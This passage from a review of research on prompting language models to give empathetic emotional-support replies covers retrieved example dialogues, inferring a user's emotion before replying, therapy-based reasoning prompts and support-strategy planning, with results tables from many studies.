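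The personal stories in the human replies often contained information. One caregiver (in paraphrase) thought turning off the stove would be enough, until their mother found another way to use it. The models kept the reassurance of these stories but lost most of the detail. Goel and colleagues recommend that a model validate feelings without claiming experience, as in "Many caregivers describe similar emotions", and make clear where any knowledge of other caregivers comes from. By that standard, "many caregivers have shared with me" is also misleading. The researchers analysed only the wording and didn't ask caregivers how they felt about it.

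Developers who use few-shot prompting can read the examples beforehand and cut any line that only a person could truthfully say. This is harder with automatic retrieval, because they don't know in advance which of thousands of dialogues the system will retrieve for a given message.

### Retrieved examples on newer models

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the most recent direct comparison in *ESCRAG-R1*. They mainly wanted to train a model that uses retrieved examples, but they also tested ordinary models with and without three retrieved examples on ESConv conversations. GPT-5-chat scored the replies on seven measures, including emotional impact (how supported the client would feel) and strategic coherence (whether the reply makes sense as a counselling move).

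| Model | Average of all seven | Emotional impact | Strategic coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.23 → 8.59 | 8.19 → 8.79 | 8.87 → 8.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.16 → 8.21 | 8.20 → 8.73 | 8.71 → 8.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.59 → 7.97 | 7.62 → 8.31 | 8.49 → 8.22 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 7.12 → 7.30 | 7.18 → 7.93 | 7.97 → 7.18 |

Examples still raised the average score for every model, and the gain was largest for emotional impact. But the three small models scored lower on strategic coherence, which suggests that they copied the examples' supportive tone whether or not it suited the moment. GPT-4o improved on both measures. The model that Liu and colleagues trained scored 8.44 with two examples and 8.63 with three, but adding a fourth did not help (8.61).

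The size of the gain is doubtful because the judge, GPT-5-chat, had also helped to choose the examples. It picked the better of GPT-4o's candidate replies using the same criteria that it later used for scoring, so a model that imitated the examples was imitating replies that already met those criteria well. Human annotators compared the newly trained model's replies with those of its rivals, but they did not compare GPT-4o's replies with and without examples. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models that are warmer by default may gain less from examples.

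Examples can also do harm. *In-Context Examples Matter* (2025) tested models on naming the emotion in a conversation and found that adding examples without further training gave worse results than using none. *Leveraging Chain of Thought towards Empathetic Spoken Dialogue without Corresponding Question-Answering Data* (2025) studied a voice assistant and found that examples with worked reasoning raised its empathy rating from 3.14 to 3.43 but cut its content rating from 3.37 to 1.79. The replies sounded empathetic but often had little to do with what the user had said.

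A milder version of this appears in a conversation that Liu and colleagues present as a success. A client whose friends make hurtful jokes asks whether to keep spending time with them. A model trained without retrieval offers to explore what boundaries the client might want to set. The retrieved examples describe counsellors who avoid direct advice and reassure clients that they don't have to go through things alone. The model trained with retrieval doesn't mention boundaries and adds, "Remember, you're not alone in this". Liu and colleagues prefer the second reply for its warmth and for not giving advice too early, though neither reply answers the client's direct question.

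## Inferring the user's emotion and situation before replying

Example dialogues show a model how other people have replied but contain no information about the current user. In two-stage generation, the model first writes down what the user probably feels and why, then uses this description to write a reply. The method adapts chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Researchers first used chain-of-thought prompting mostly for arithmetic and logic problems.

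The first stage gives the model no new facts, because it draws only on the user's messages. But Bollepally and colleagues' results suggest that a model can detect an emotion without showing it in the reply. Once the model has written "grief, after losing a pet", those words can influence every word of the reply.

### The two prompts

Qian and colleagues add two prompts to their usual template. The first begins "Don't rush to reply yet, let's think step by step" and asks what the user's emotion may be and what situation may have led to it. The second is "Now combine your thoughts with the existing dialogue context and give your response." They write the procedure as a product of two probabilities. With X standing for the whole of the original prompt, including the dialogue so far, it is:

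P(Y | X) = P(e, s | X) × P(Y | e, s)

Y is the reply, and e and s are the emotion and situation the model infers. The first factor is the probability of inferring e and s from the prompt, and the second is the probability of then writing Y.

The equation doesn't quite match the prompts. Its second factor conditions the reply only on the inferred emotion and situation, but the second prompt tells the model to use the dialogue too, so the factor should be P(Y | e, s, X). With the user's own words still available, the model can recover from a poor guess about the emotion or situation.

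The equation also covers only one guess. The total probability of a reply is a sum over every emotion and situation that the model might have inferred:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(e, s | X) × P(Y | e, s, X)

Suppose a user's dog died during an operation, and the model's first stage outputs "grief" with probability 0.5, "guilt" with 0.3 and "anger" with 0.2 (all numbers here are invented). The probability of a reply telling the user that it wasn't their fault is 0.6 after "guilt", 0.05 after "grief" and 0 after "anger". Across the three labels, the probability of that reply is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.205. If the first stage outputs "grief", it drops to 0.05. A person who thought the user might feel guilty could gently ask about it, but a model that has already written "grief" is less likely to.

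Qian and colleagues ran ChatGPT at temperature 0, which makes its output nearly deterministic, so each dialogue got one first-stage answer. That answer could still be tentative, because they asked the model what the emotion "may be" and did not limit it to naming one.

### What the first stage changes in the reply

In the conversation about the man whose dream girl seemed to like someone else, ChatGPT's plain reply was to approve of his plan to talk to her and wish him luck. In the two-stage reply, it said it was sorry he was "feeling sad about the situation", mentioned that she was out of the country, which the plain reply had left out, and asked how he might approach the conversation. The two-stage reply also had more emotional content.

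The man had already written "I feel very sad about it", so the model didn't need to infer his emotion. The first stage seems to have helped by making the model mention what he had told it.

The reply to the speaker who missed the 1990s changed similarly. The two-stage reply named a "sense of nostalgia" and asked for a favourite memory, while the plain reply did neither. In a third conversation, about someone terrified of fast trains, the two replies were nearly the same because the plain one already acknowledged the fear and asked a question. Qian and colleagues chose which examples to print, but readers in their experiment did generally prefer the two-stage replies.

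### How often the guess is right

ChatGPT's inferred emotion matched the dataset's label in 39.18% of cases. Random guessing among the 32 labels would match about 3%. The best of the small models that Qian and colleagues compared reached 38.92%, with the advantage of having been trained on the dataset.

The guesses are better than the figure suggests, because many of the labels overlap. The conversation about the 1990s is labelled "sentimental", but "nostalgic" is also one of the 32 labels, so a model that answered "nostalgic" would get no credit. The train conversation is labelled "apprehensive", although the speaker wrote "I was so scared".

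The accuracy also varies between papers. *Cause-Aware Empathetic Response Generation via Chain-of-Thought Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports 48.74% for the same method on the same version of ChatGPT, and 47.42% for ChatGPT without it. The teams may have matched the model's wording to the labels differently. If Chen and colleagues' figures are right, the explicit stage barely improved emotion recognition. Their baseline must also have produced some emotion label to be scored, so it may have included a simple first stage of its own.

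Qian and colleagues then tested whether better guesses would change the replies. In one run they replaced the model's inferred emotion with the dataset's label, and in another they replaced its inferred situation with the speaker's own description.

| First-stage result | BERTScore | BLEU, up to two words | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own guess | 0.8671 | 4.99 | 16.90 |
| True emotion | 0.8702 | 5.49 | 15.92 |
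| True situation | 0.8690 | 5.25 | 15.98 |

When the model was given the true information instead of its own guesses, its replies were closer to the human listeners' wording but less varied. The emotion labels may have reduced variety because they come from a fixed list of 32 words, whereas the model's guesses can use any words. That wouldn't explain the similar loss with the true situation, which speakers described freely.

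The gains in similarity are small. Even with the true emotion, the replies were less similar to the listeners' wording than ChatGPT's plain replies, which had a BERTScore of 0.8733. The published human comparisons don't include the replies written with true labels, so it is unclear whether readers would notice any improvement.

### When a wrong guess matters

Accuracy counts every mismatch equally, but some mismatches hardly affect the reply. The messages and replies below are invented.

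**Example: a harmless and a harmful mistake**

| User's message | Actual emotion | First-stage guess | Reply based on the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three interviews, and they gave the job to someone else." | Disappointed | Sad | "I'm sorry. That must hurt after you put so much into it." |
| "The vet said it was routine. She never woke up." | Grief | Anger | "You have every right to be furious. Have you thought about making a complaint?" |

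"Sad" and "disappointed" call for much the same response, so the first user would probably never notice the mistake. The second reply tells a grieving person that they feel something else and then gives them a task. Its specificity makes the mistake worse, whereas a general reply such as "I'm so sorry for your loss" avoids the mistake by not naming an emotion.

In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models on nearly 34,000 Reddit posts whose writers had named their own emotions. They hid the emotion word and had each model fill it in. The posts contained 251 different emotion words, and the models often missed the exact one. Some models still captured the basic emotions behind the hidden word when they chose a different one, as in the first row of the table.

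One of the posts shows how a more serious mistake could arise. The writer has just got a role in a film, but the missing word is "afraid". The director doesn't know that the writer has no acting experience and struggles to memorize lines. A first stage that inferred the emotion from the event alone would produce "excited", and the reply would probably start with congratulations.

Newer models still make such mistakes. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) tested how well models infer what users were thinking during real conversations. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview mistook a user's frustration with an overlong answer for approval. In another, GPT-5.4 inferred that a user was dissatisfied because they clarified that they didn't have a microwave, when the user appreciated the answer. These were selected failures, so they don't show how often current models get emotions wrong, and the conversations weren't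 specifically about emotional support. *ThoughtTrace* attributes the failures to models relying on nearby wording instead of the user's underlying intent or feeling. Asking a model to write down its guess about the user's emotion wouldn't necessarily fix that.

### Inferring the cause of the emotion

Chen and colleagues object to the two-stage method because a model free to describe the user's situation may describe one that the dialogue doesn't support. They instead have the model copy out the user's own words that explain the emotion. In one of their conversations, a speaker is frustrated because her husband took the bathroom apart six months ago and hasn't finished the repairs. Her latest message says she has called a contractor, but the system identifies her earlier complaint about the bathroom as the cause of her frustration.

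Chen and colleagues asked people to score replies to 200 dialogues from 1 to 5. ChatGPT scored 4.30 for empathy with Qian and colleagues' two-stage method and 4.12 without it. Coherence rose slightly, from 4.15 to 4.23, and fluency fell from 4.78 to 4.65. Only these human ratings are clearly new evidence for the two-stage method, because most of the automatic scores they report for the two versions of ChatGPT are identical to those in the earlier paper.

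Their own system scored higher still, at 4.51. They fine-tuned a small model, LLaMA-7b, to state the emotion and its cause before replying, with added commonsense knowledge and five example dialogues. Without the fine-tuning it scored only 3.65, so the result is weak evidence for putting the same request in a prompt, at least with a model that small.

The wording of the intermediate step also affected empathy scores. Replies scored 4.51 when the model first wrote "He feels [emotion] because he says [cause]", and 4.02 when it only listed the emotion and the cause. Chen and colleagues think the word "because" helped the model connect the two. They tested this only on fine-tuned models.

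### Personality and psychological cues

*Cue-CoT* (2023) broadens the first stage to include the user's personality and psychological state as well as their emotion. In its one-step version, the model writes its description of the user and its reply in a single output. In its multi-step version, the model writes the description in response to one prompt and the reply in response to another, as in Qian and colleagues' method.

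The experiment covered about 7,300 dialogues from three English and three Chinese datasets. ChatGPT compared each *Cue-CoT* reply with the same model's reply to a standard prompt. The table shows how often ChatGPT judged the *Cue-CoT* reply more acceptable on EmpatheticDialogues when the prompt contained no examples.

| Model | One step | Multiple steps |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 35% | 86% |
| Vicuna-7B | 65% | 91% |
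| ChatGPT | 90% | 97% |

Splitting the work into separate prompts helped the weaker models most. Alpaca often failed to follow the longer one-step instructions. It sometimes wrote only the description of the user or only the reply, without labeling which it was, so a user could end up reading an analysis of their psychological state instead of a supportive reply.

The gains were smaller in Chinese. ChatGPT's multi-step replies won 61% of the comparisons for acceptability on D4, the Chinese dataset of empathetic dialogues, and 56% on a set of counselling questions.

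The very high English win rates need some caution because the judge was sensitive to the order of the replies. The main experiment put the standard reply first and the *Cue-CoT* reply second. Three master's students compared 100 sampled pairs from each dataset. For multi-step replies on EmpatheticDialogues, their choices about acceptability matched the judge's 82% of the time in that order. When the *Cue-CoT* reply came first, they matched only 51% of the time, which is about chance with two options.

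Even in the better order, agreement corrected for chance was low (kappa = 0.32). High raw agreement with a low kappa usually means that both sides mostly chose the same option, so the students probably preferred the *Cue-CoT* replies too, but less than 97% of the time.

A third step, in which the model planned what to pay attention to, had mixed results. When ChatGPT replied from the plan alone, its win rate for acceptability rose from 97% to 99% on EmpatheticDialogues but fell from 61% to 56% on D4.

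*Cue-CoT* did not check whether the inferred cues were correct. It argues that many different readings of a user can lead to an acceptable reply, and that even a wrong reading sometimes does. The harmless mistake in the earlier example fits this argument. A high win rate is therefore not evidence that the model understood the user.

### Therapy-based and perspective-taking prompts

Other methods tell the model how to think about the user. *Chain of Empathy* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents four prompts based on schools of psychotherapy. All four have the model find words that express the person's emotion and then consider what in the person or situation led to it. They differ in what the model should look for, such as negative patterns of thought in the prompt based on cognitive-behavioural therapy.

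The researchers gave an early GPT-3.5 model these prompts along with 1,480 Reddit posts from the EPITOME data. For each post, the model wrote a reply and chose the most suitable of EPITOME's three components. The researchers then compared its choice with the component that a human commenter had used.

| Prompt | Matched the human's component | Chose exploration when the human did | Chose interpretation when the human did |
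|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 34.0% | 86.6% | 0% |
| Cognitive-behavioural | 31.9% | 54.3% | 26.0% |
| Dialectical behaviour | 33.4% | 58.2% | 6.0% |
| Person-centred | 33.6% | 75.7% | 1.6% |
| Reality therapy | 33.6% | 66.4% | 4.4% |

The three components were almost equally common in the sample, so random guessing would match about a third of the time. None of the prompts did noticeably better, but they did change which component the model chose. Without reasoning, it chose exploration most of the time, while the cognitive-behavioural prompt gave the most even mix.

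Matching the commenters' replies isn't a very good test. One person asked for help with anxiety after a violent fight between her parents, and the human reply in the dataset was "Everything is wrong with people." The model's reply, written with the prompt based on dialectical behaviour therapy, said the fight wasn't her fault and asked how it could support her. Most people would presumably prefer the model's reply, but the experiment included no reader ratings.

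Telling a model to reason may not be enough by itself. Lee, Lee and colleagues found in a workshop paper, *Investigating the Effects of Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought on Empathetic Dialogue Generation*, that "Let's think step by step" did not sufficiently improve the empathetic reasoning of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Compared with that prompt, one that put one participant in the other's shoes improved accuracy on emotion by 21% and on intent by 7%. Qian and colleagues' first prompt contains the same step-by-step phrase, so its specific questions about emotion and situation may account for most of its effect.

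In a related method, Emotional Chain-of-Thought, the model identifies and explains both participants' emotions before it writes a reply. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the method is promising for recognizing emotions, but notes that people have to write the steps by hand for each task and that models can still misread the cues.

### Longer chains and a second model

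Some systems use one model for the reasoning and another to write the reply. *Rational Sensibility* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, CoNECT. A classifier first predicts the user's emotion. LLaMA2-70b, in the role of a compassionate psychologist, then uses that label and the whole dialogue to explain what the user is going through. Finally, a smaller model trained for the task writes the reply from this explanation and other inputs.

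Removing LLaMA's explanation lowered the system's accuracy in recognizing emotions from 53.44% to 48.35%, but made its replies more varied, with the share of distinct word pairs rising from 7.73% to 8.79%. The explanation thus reduced variety, as supplying the true emotion did in Qian and colleagues' experiment. Replies may become more alike when the user's emotion is specified more definitely, though two experiments with such different designs can't establish that.

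CoNECT's results depend on training, so they don't show how the same chain would perform as a prompt. TRACE, by Liu and colleagues, uses a longer sequence in which one component identifies the emotion, another identifies its cause, a third chooses a strategy and a fourth writes the reply. Each extra step gives the system more information, but any mistake in one step carries over to the next.

Examples can also teach the intermediate step. For *Can Large Language Models be Used to Provide Psychological Counselling?* (2024), counsellors annotated role-played sessions in Japanese with the key points and intention behind each of the counsellor's turns. The prompt put these notes in brackets before the turns, and GPT-4 followed the pattern by writing an intention before each reply. The notes describe what the counsellor is trying to do as well as what the client feels, so this step overlaps with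 choosing a support strategy.

### Models that already reason before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. They may already infer the user's emotion, in which case an explicit first stage would add less. The clearest test would be to run Qian and colleagues' two prompts on a 2026 reasoning model and compare the results with the model's ordinary replies. None of the experiments here does that, but several come close.

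Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with and without a thinking step before each reply. The reward came from a language model that played a distressed user and updated a score for its emotional state after every reply. On a benchmark that uses the same kind of simulated user, Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.3 out of 100 before training. With one training algorithm, it reached 61.7 without thinking and 79.2 with it. With another, the gap was much smaller, at 68.3 without thinking and 72.0 with it.

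In this experiment, with the first algorithm, a model acting as judge rated the thinking version better at recognizing and validating deeper emotions, and the other version better at practical solutions. According to Wang and colleagues, models trained without a thinking step tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you".

The two prompts differed in more than the thinking step. Only the prompt without thinking told the model that friendly replies are usually brief and casual and use interjections, and those instructions could explain some of the gap. The users were also simulated, so the scores show what one language model favors in another's replies.

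Comparisons between existing models are harder to interpret because the models differ in much more than whether they reason before answering. On the same benchmark, GPT-4o scored 79.9 and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 62.7. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons, scored highest at 82.4. In everyday conversations, o3 slightly outscored GPT-4o (83.0 against 80.9). These scores therefore don't show that reasoning makes a model less supportive.

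*The Thinking Therapist* (2025) found a less consistent benefit when it compared models with and without explicit reasoning as providers of acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to accept difficult feelings and act on their values. Reasoning raised the therapeutic empathy score of a model fine-tuned to imitate example sessions from 4.72 to about 5.07, but that model was still the weakest of the three kinds tested. Reasoning made no statistically significant difference to the strongest model, which also learned from comparisons between better and worse replies (5.68 with reasoning, 5.76 without), or to the standard instruction-following model, which is the closest to ordinary prompting.

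These results suggest that an explicit reasoning step helps most when a model's replies are otherwise weak. That would also explain why Alpaca gained the most from separate prompts in *Cue-CoT*. However, Wang and colleagues' best model improved a great deal with thinking, so the evidence is mixed.

Written reasoning may also not always change which emotion a model infers. *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues, 2024) tested chain-of-thought prompting on tasks about emotion and morality, and found that the larger models' answers still relied mostly on their priors. A model whose prior links getting a film role with excitement might write several sentences of reasoning and still answer "excited".

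Much recent work trains models to do this reasoning instead of asking for it in a prompt. *Empathy-R1* (2025) uses four layers of reasoning: emotion and context, cause and belief, the user's intent, and a response strategy. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) uses a similar sequence of context, cognition, emotion and support plan. *CARE* (2025), which also trains the reasoning, reports significant improvements in both the reasoning and the quality of support. The drop from 4.51 to 3.65 without fine-tuning showed that training and prompting can give quite different results.

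Even if a separate first stage adds little warmth to a reasoning model's replies, a developer may still want one because it produces a short description of the user that the developer can inspect, correct or discard before the model responds. For example, if the user has mentioned a death and said nothing angry, the developer might drop a guess of "anger" and let the model reply from the dialogue alone.

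## Choosing a support strategy before writing the reply

Knowing that a user is grieving doesn't settle how to respond. A supporter could ask about the dog, put the grief into words or suggest a day off work. In strategy planning, a model first chooses one of these moves and then writes a reply to fit it. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, write the two steps as:

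S ~ P(· | I, C)

R ~ P(· | I, C, S)

The model picks a support strategy (S) based on the conversation so far (C) and background information (I), then uses all three to write the reply (R). The background comes from a survey that ESConv's help-seekers filled in before they chatted, and includes their emotion and situation. One model can do both steps, or a separate model, called a planner, can pick the strategy.

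### One message, three strategies

The replies below are invented. All three answer "My dog died on Sunday and I can't face work tomorrow."

| Strategy | Reply | Emotional content |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "What are you dreading most about tomorrow?" | Picks up the user's dread but doesn't mention grief |
| Reflection of feelings | "You're heartbroken, and acting normal at work so soon must feel impossible." | Names the emotion and shows an understanding of the situation |
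| Providing suggestions | "You could email your manager tonight and ask for the day off." | None |

On the EPITOME scale, the question would score for exploration and the reflection for interpretation, while the suggestion would not score at all. None of the three expresses the supporter's own concern, so none would score for emotional reaction. The choice of strategy therefore determines much of the reply's emotional content before the model writes it.

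A strategy label doesn't fully determine the wording of a reply. In a conversation printed in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, DeepSeek-R1 labelled its first turn "Question" but opened it with "It sounds like you're holding onto a lot of sadness".

### Which strategies models prefer

Kang and colleagues had three models choose the supporter's next strategy at 4,833 points in ESConv conversations. The prompt defined all eight strategies. The table shows how often the human supporters and the models chose four of them.

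| Strategy | Human supporters | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation and reassurance | 17.9% | 60.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% |
| Question | 16.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 19.6% |
| Providing suggestions | 16.1% | 20.7% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| Reflection of feelings | 12.0% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 11.0% |

GPT-4 chose reassurance more than three times as often as the human supporters did, and it hardly ever asked a question. It matched the human's choice 22.1% of the time, compared with 12.6% for random picks. The match rate understates how well it chose by a little, because more than one strategy often suits a message, but this can't explain why it asked so few questions.

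To put a number on such preferences, Kang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. Whenever the model picks strategy i where the human picked j, i "beats" j. The method then finds a strength p for each strategy that best fits the results, using the rule:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Suppose there were only two strategies, and a model reassured 30 times where the human had asked a question, but asked a question only 10 times where the human had reassured. Reassurance would be three times as strong. The strengths are scaled to average 1, which gives 1.5 and 0.5. Preference bias, B, is their standard deviation across the N strategies:

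B = √( Σ (pᵢ − 1)² / N )

In this example, B is 0.5. With eight strategies, B can range from 0 to about 2.65, which it reaches when one strategy has all the strength. GPT-4 scored 1.35, ChatGPT 1.38 and LLaMA2-70B 0.47. A low score means only that a model's preferences are even. LLaMA2-70B scored lower than GPT-4 but matched the human's choice less often.

GPT-4's choices of strategy were least accurate early in conversations, when supporters are still exploring the problem. Kang and colleagues also found that most of the models they tested offered empathy before they had enough information about the problem. Kang and colleagues think this could make a help-seeker uncomfortable.

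More recent work also finds that models use some strategies much more than others, though not always reassurance. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares people and models as supporters, found that models relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgment and encouragement. Their replies sounded consistently warm but often lacked deeper personalization. Baldo and colleagues found that the three 2026 models in their therapy experiment asked far more questions than human therapists did. Their prompt gave the models the role of a clinician, so the strategy a model uses most may depend on the role as well as on the model.

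### Correcting the choice with a prompt

Kang and colleagues tested two groups of methods for reducing the bias. In self-correction, the model works only from its own output. It revises its first reply, critiques that reply before revising it, or describes the user's state before choosing a strategy. The other group uses outside help. The table gives ChatGPT's results. Macro F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 100 and weights every strategy equally.

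| Method | New training? | Macro F1 | Preference bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | No | 13.50 | 1.38 |
| Revise the reply | No | 13.40 | 1.60 |
| Criticize, then revise | No | 12.37 | 1.53 |
| Describe the user's state first | No | 9.55 | 1.56 |
| Add commonsense inferences | No | 12.78 | 0.95 |
| Add four random examples | No | 16.91 | 0.82 |
| Use a separate planner | Yes | 21.09 | 0.36 |

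All three kinds of self-correction made ChatGPT's preferences among support strategies more uneven, and further rounds of revision made it favour its preferred strategies even more. Its choices were least accurate when it described the user's state first, a step similar to the two-stage method for inferring emotion. A model can apparently describe what someone feels without getting better at choosing a support strategy.

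Example dialogues were the most effective method that needed no training. One example cut the bias to 1.00 and four cut it to 0.82, but with sixteen it rose to 1.14 because ChatGPT increasingly chose the catch-all category "others". The strategies used in the examples made little difference.

Crowdworkers' ratings only partly matched the bias scores. Overall, they preferred the replies written with four examples to ChatGPT's ordinary replies by 57% to 18%, with the rest tied. But they also preferred the replies that ChatGPT had criticized and revised, by 51% to 25%, even though this method had increased the bias. Kang and colleagues point out that self-correction produced more poor replies, meaning those rated below 3 out of 5 for the help-seeker's likely satisfaction. The criticize-and-revise method raised the share of poor replies from 16.7% to 17.4%, which is too small a change to mean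 much, while simple revision raised it to 21.2%.

*Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result with two small models. On the same ESConv test set, criticizing and revising cut the bias of Qwen2.5-7B from 2.22 to 1.16 and raised its macro F1 from 8.13 to 13.36. Its bias started near the maximum, so it had more room to improve than ChatGPT. On ExTES, a dataset with 16 strategies, no prompting method helped much. Every bias score with prompting was between 3.81 and 3.87, and 3.87 is the maximum for 16 strategies if Zhou and colleagues scaled the strengths in the same way. Self-correction therefore doesn't always make the bias worse, but it doesn't reliably reduce it.

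Baldo and colleagues report the most promising prompting result for current models. They defined ten therapeutic moves, such as inquiry, interpretation and action planning, and offered each one as a tool, a function that the model calls before it responds. This roughly halved the average gap between the models' mix of moves and the clinicians', and raised agreement with the clinician on individual turns by 7 to 9 percentage points. Putting the same list in the system prompt had little effect, possibly because a model can read a list without acting on it, whereas calling a tool commits it to a move before it starts writing. The experiment didn't test whether the change helped clients.

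Listing strategies in the prompt made some difference in *ESCoT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). ChatGPT wrote both sides of conversations about 60 situations, and 15 people with a background in psychological counselling ranked them alongside the original ESConv conversations. For helpfulness, ChatGPT's conversations won 53% of their comparisons when the prompt listed no strategies, 53% when it listed ESConv's, and 63% when it added six more, such as summarizing and imagery. The raters were judging scripts, though, and real users wouldn't follow ChatGPT's lead as readily as the ones it wrote.

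### TRACE: planning with four prompted stages

TRACE, the four-stage pipeline by Liu and colleagues, uses only prompts to GPT-4o, and each stage can use the results of the earlier ones. The last column shows how varied the replies were when the researchers removed a stage. With all four stages, 48.1% of word pairs were distinct.

| Stage | What it passes on | Distinct word pairs without it |
|---|---|---|
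| Emotion | One of six basic emotions | 46.1% |
| Cause | The turns that triggered the emotion, a summary of the cause and a category for it | 46.4% |
| Strategy | Emotional reaction, interpretation or exploration | 40.1% |
| Reply | The finished reply | Not tested |

Removing the strategy stage reduced variety the most of the three removals, but Liu and colleagues didn't report the effect on empathy. The three strategies are EPITOME's components, so the planner has no option for practical advice, such as suggesting that the dog owner email their manager.

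GPT-4o, which also wrote the replies, rated TRACE's replies more empathetic than those of plainly prompted GPT-4o in 80% of comparisons on 100 samples. No people rated the replies. The comparison tests the whole pipeline, including its retrieved examples, so it doesn't show how much the planning contributed.

### What training adds

The best planner in Kang and colleagues' experiment was a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on ESConv's strategy labels. It chose the strategy, and either ChatGPT or LLaMA2-70B wrote the reply. Macro F1 (21.09) and bias (0.36) were therefore the same for both models.

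Kang and colleagues compare this with the contact hypothesis from social psychology, that contact between groups can reduce prejudice. A simpler explanation is that the planner had learned from the choices of ESConv's supporters and overrode ChatGPT's preferences without changing them. Crowdworkers still preferred the replies written with the planner to ChatGPT's ordinary replies by 61% to 25%, and the share of poor replies fell from 16.7% to 8.0%.

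Training can make a model choose strategies more accurately but still leave it with a strong preference for one. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen's macro F1 on ESConv to 22.10, but its bias was 1.79, compared with 1.19 when the prompt included two examples. Their own method added reinforcement learning that rewarded consistent choices on conversations where the model sometimes or always chose correctly, and varied choices where it never did. This lowered the bias to 1.12 and raised macro F1 to 26.16. Human raters compared only the trained versions, so their ratings don't show how any of them compare with a prompted model.

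**Several strategies in one turn**

These experiments allow one strategy per turn, but ESConv's supporters used two or more in 17.7% of their turns. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, from April 2026, lets the model do the same. Before replying, the model fills in a plan with four fields. For the dog owner, it might read as follows (the entries are invented):

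| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | The user's dog died on Sunday, and they are due at work tomorrow. |
| Cognition | The user thinks they won't be able to cope in front of colleagues. |
| Emotion | The user feels grief and dread. |
| Support plan | First reflect the grief, then suggest asking for a day off. |

The researchers compared two ways of writing the reply. "All-in-One" produces all the strategies and their text together. "One-by-One" produces one strategy and its text, then either stops or adds another, up to three strategies. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B for both, using plans generated by four larger models, and then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching the human supporters' strategies.

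They also tested three much larger models with prompting alone. In a second test, each model talked for up to ten turns to a help-seeker simulated by GPT-5, which also judged whether the problem had been resolved. The table shows the results for One-by-One and for a version limited to one strategy per turn.

| Model | Exact match with the human's strategies | Simulated problems resolved |
|---|---|---|
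| GPT-5, prompted | 0.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 12.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 15.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned, one strategy | 25.2% | 13.9% |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned, several strategies | 25.0% | 16.2% |
| The same, with the plan | 29.6% | 26.2% |
| The same, with the plan and reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 40.0% |

Allowing the model to use several strategies in a turn seems to have mattered less than the plan and the reinforcement learning. On its own, this change raised the number of resolved conversations from 18 to 21 out of 130, and the model used more than one strategy in only 1.1% of its turns. Even the fully trained version did so in only 7.7%.

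Three professional annotators ranked conversations from the single-strategy model and both fully trained models from 1 (best) to 3. All-in-One had the best average rank (1.66), followed by One-by-One (2.00) and the single-strategy model (2.34). In the simulation, however, All-in-One had resolved fewer problems (34.6%) than One-by-One. The single-strategy model also had neither the plan nor the reinforcement learning, so the rankings can't show what the extra strategies added.

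The prompted models' scores of zero make their conversations look worse than they were. In the printed example from DeepSeek-R1, a woman worries about a quarrel between two close friends. The model drafts a script for talking to them, she uses it, and the friends agree to a call. She reports feeling relieved but still nervous. GPT-5 scored each of the last seven turns as an improvement but not a solution, so the conversation counted as a failure.

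In the same conversation, DeepSeek-R1 did return to the strategy it tended to use, offering affirmation and reassurance in five consecutive turns. Two of those turns ended with nearly the same words about being there whenever she was ready to share how it went. The simulated help-seeker encouraged this by repeatedly thanking the model. According to *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026), systems built on language models often set their controls for the prompt or the whole dialogue, which gives them little guidance on how the strategy should change from one point to the next.

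### When the wording doesn't fit the plan

A well-chosen strategy helps only if the reply follows it. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, the planner selected providing information as the strategy, but ChatGPT's reply provided none. They suspect ChatGPT treated the strategy as inappropriate at that point. Even when ChatGPT was given the strategy the human supporter had used, 3.8% of its replies were poor.

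Average ratings varied little with how the strategy was chosen. Crowdworkers gave ChatGPT's replies 3.94 out of 5 with no assigned strategy, 3.92 with a random one, 4.00 with one ChatGPT chose and 4.06 with the one a human chose. Choosing a good strategy may therefore do more to prevent bad replies than to improve typical ones.

*ESCoT* offers some evidence on how to make the reply follow the chosen strategy. Its chain of thought has five parts: the user's emotion, the event that triggered it, the user's appraisal of that event, the reason for the strategy, and the reply. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat on dialogues annotated with this chain, then retrained it with parts of the chain removed. Three annotators scored 50 replies per version from 0 to 2. Separate annotators checked whether replies matched the chosen strategy.

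| Parts before the reply | Empathy | Coherence | Reply matches strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, trigger, appraisal, strategy reason | 1.71 | 1.65 | 85% |
| Emotion, strategy reason | 1.66 | 1.63 | 79% |
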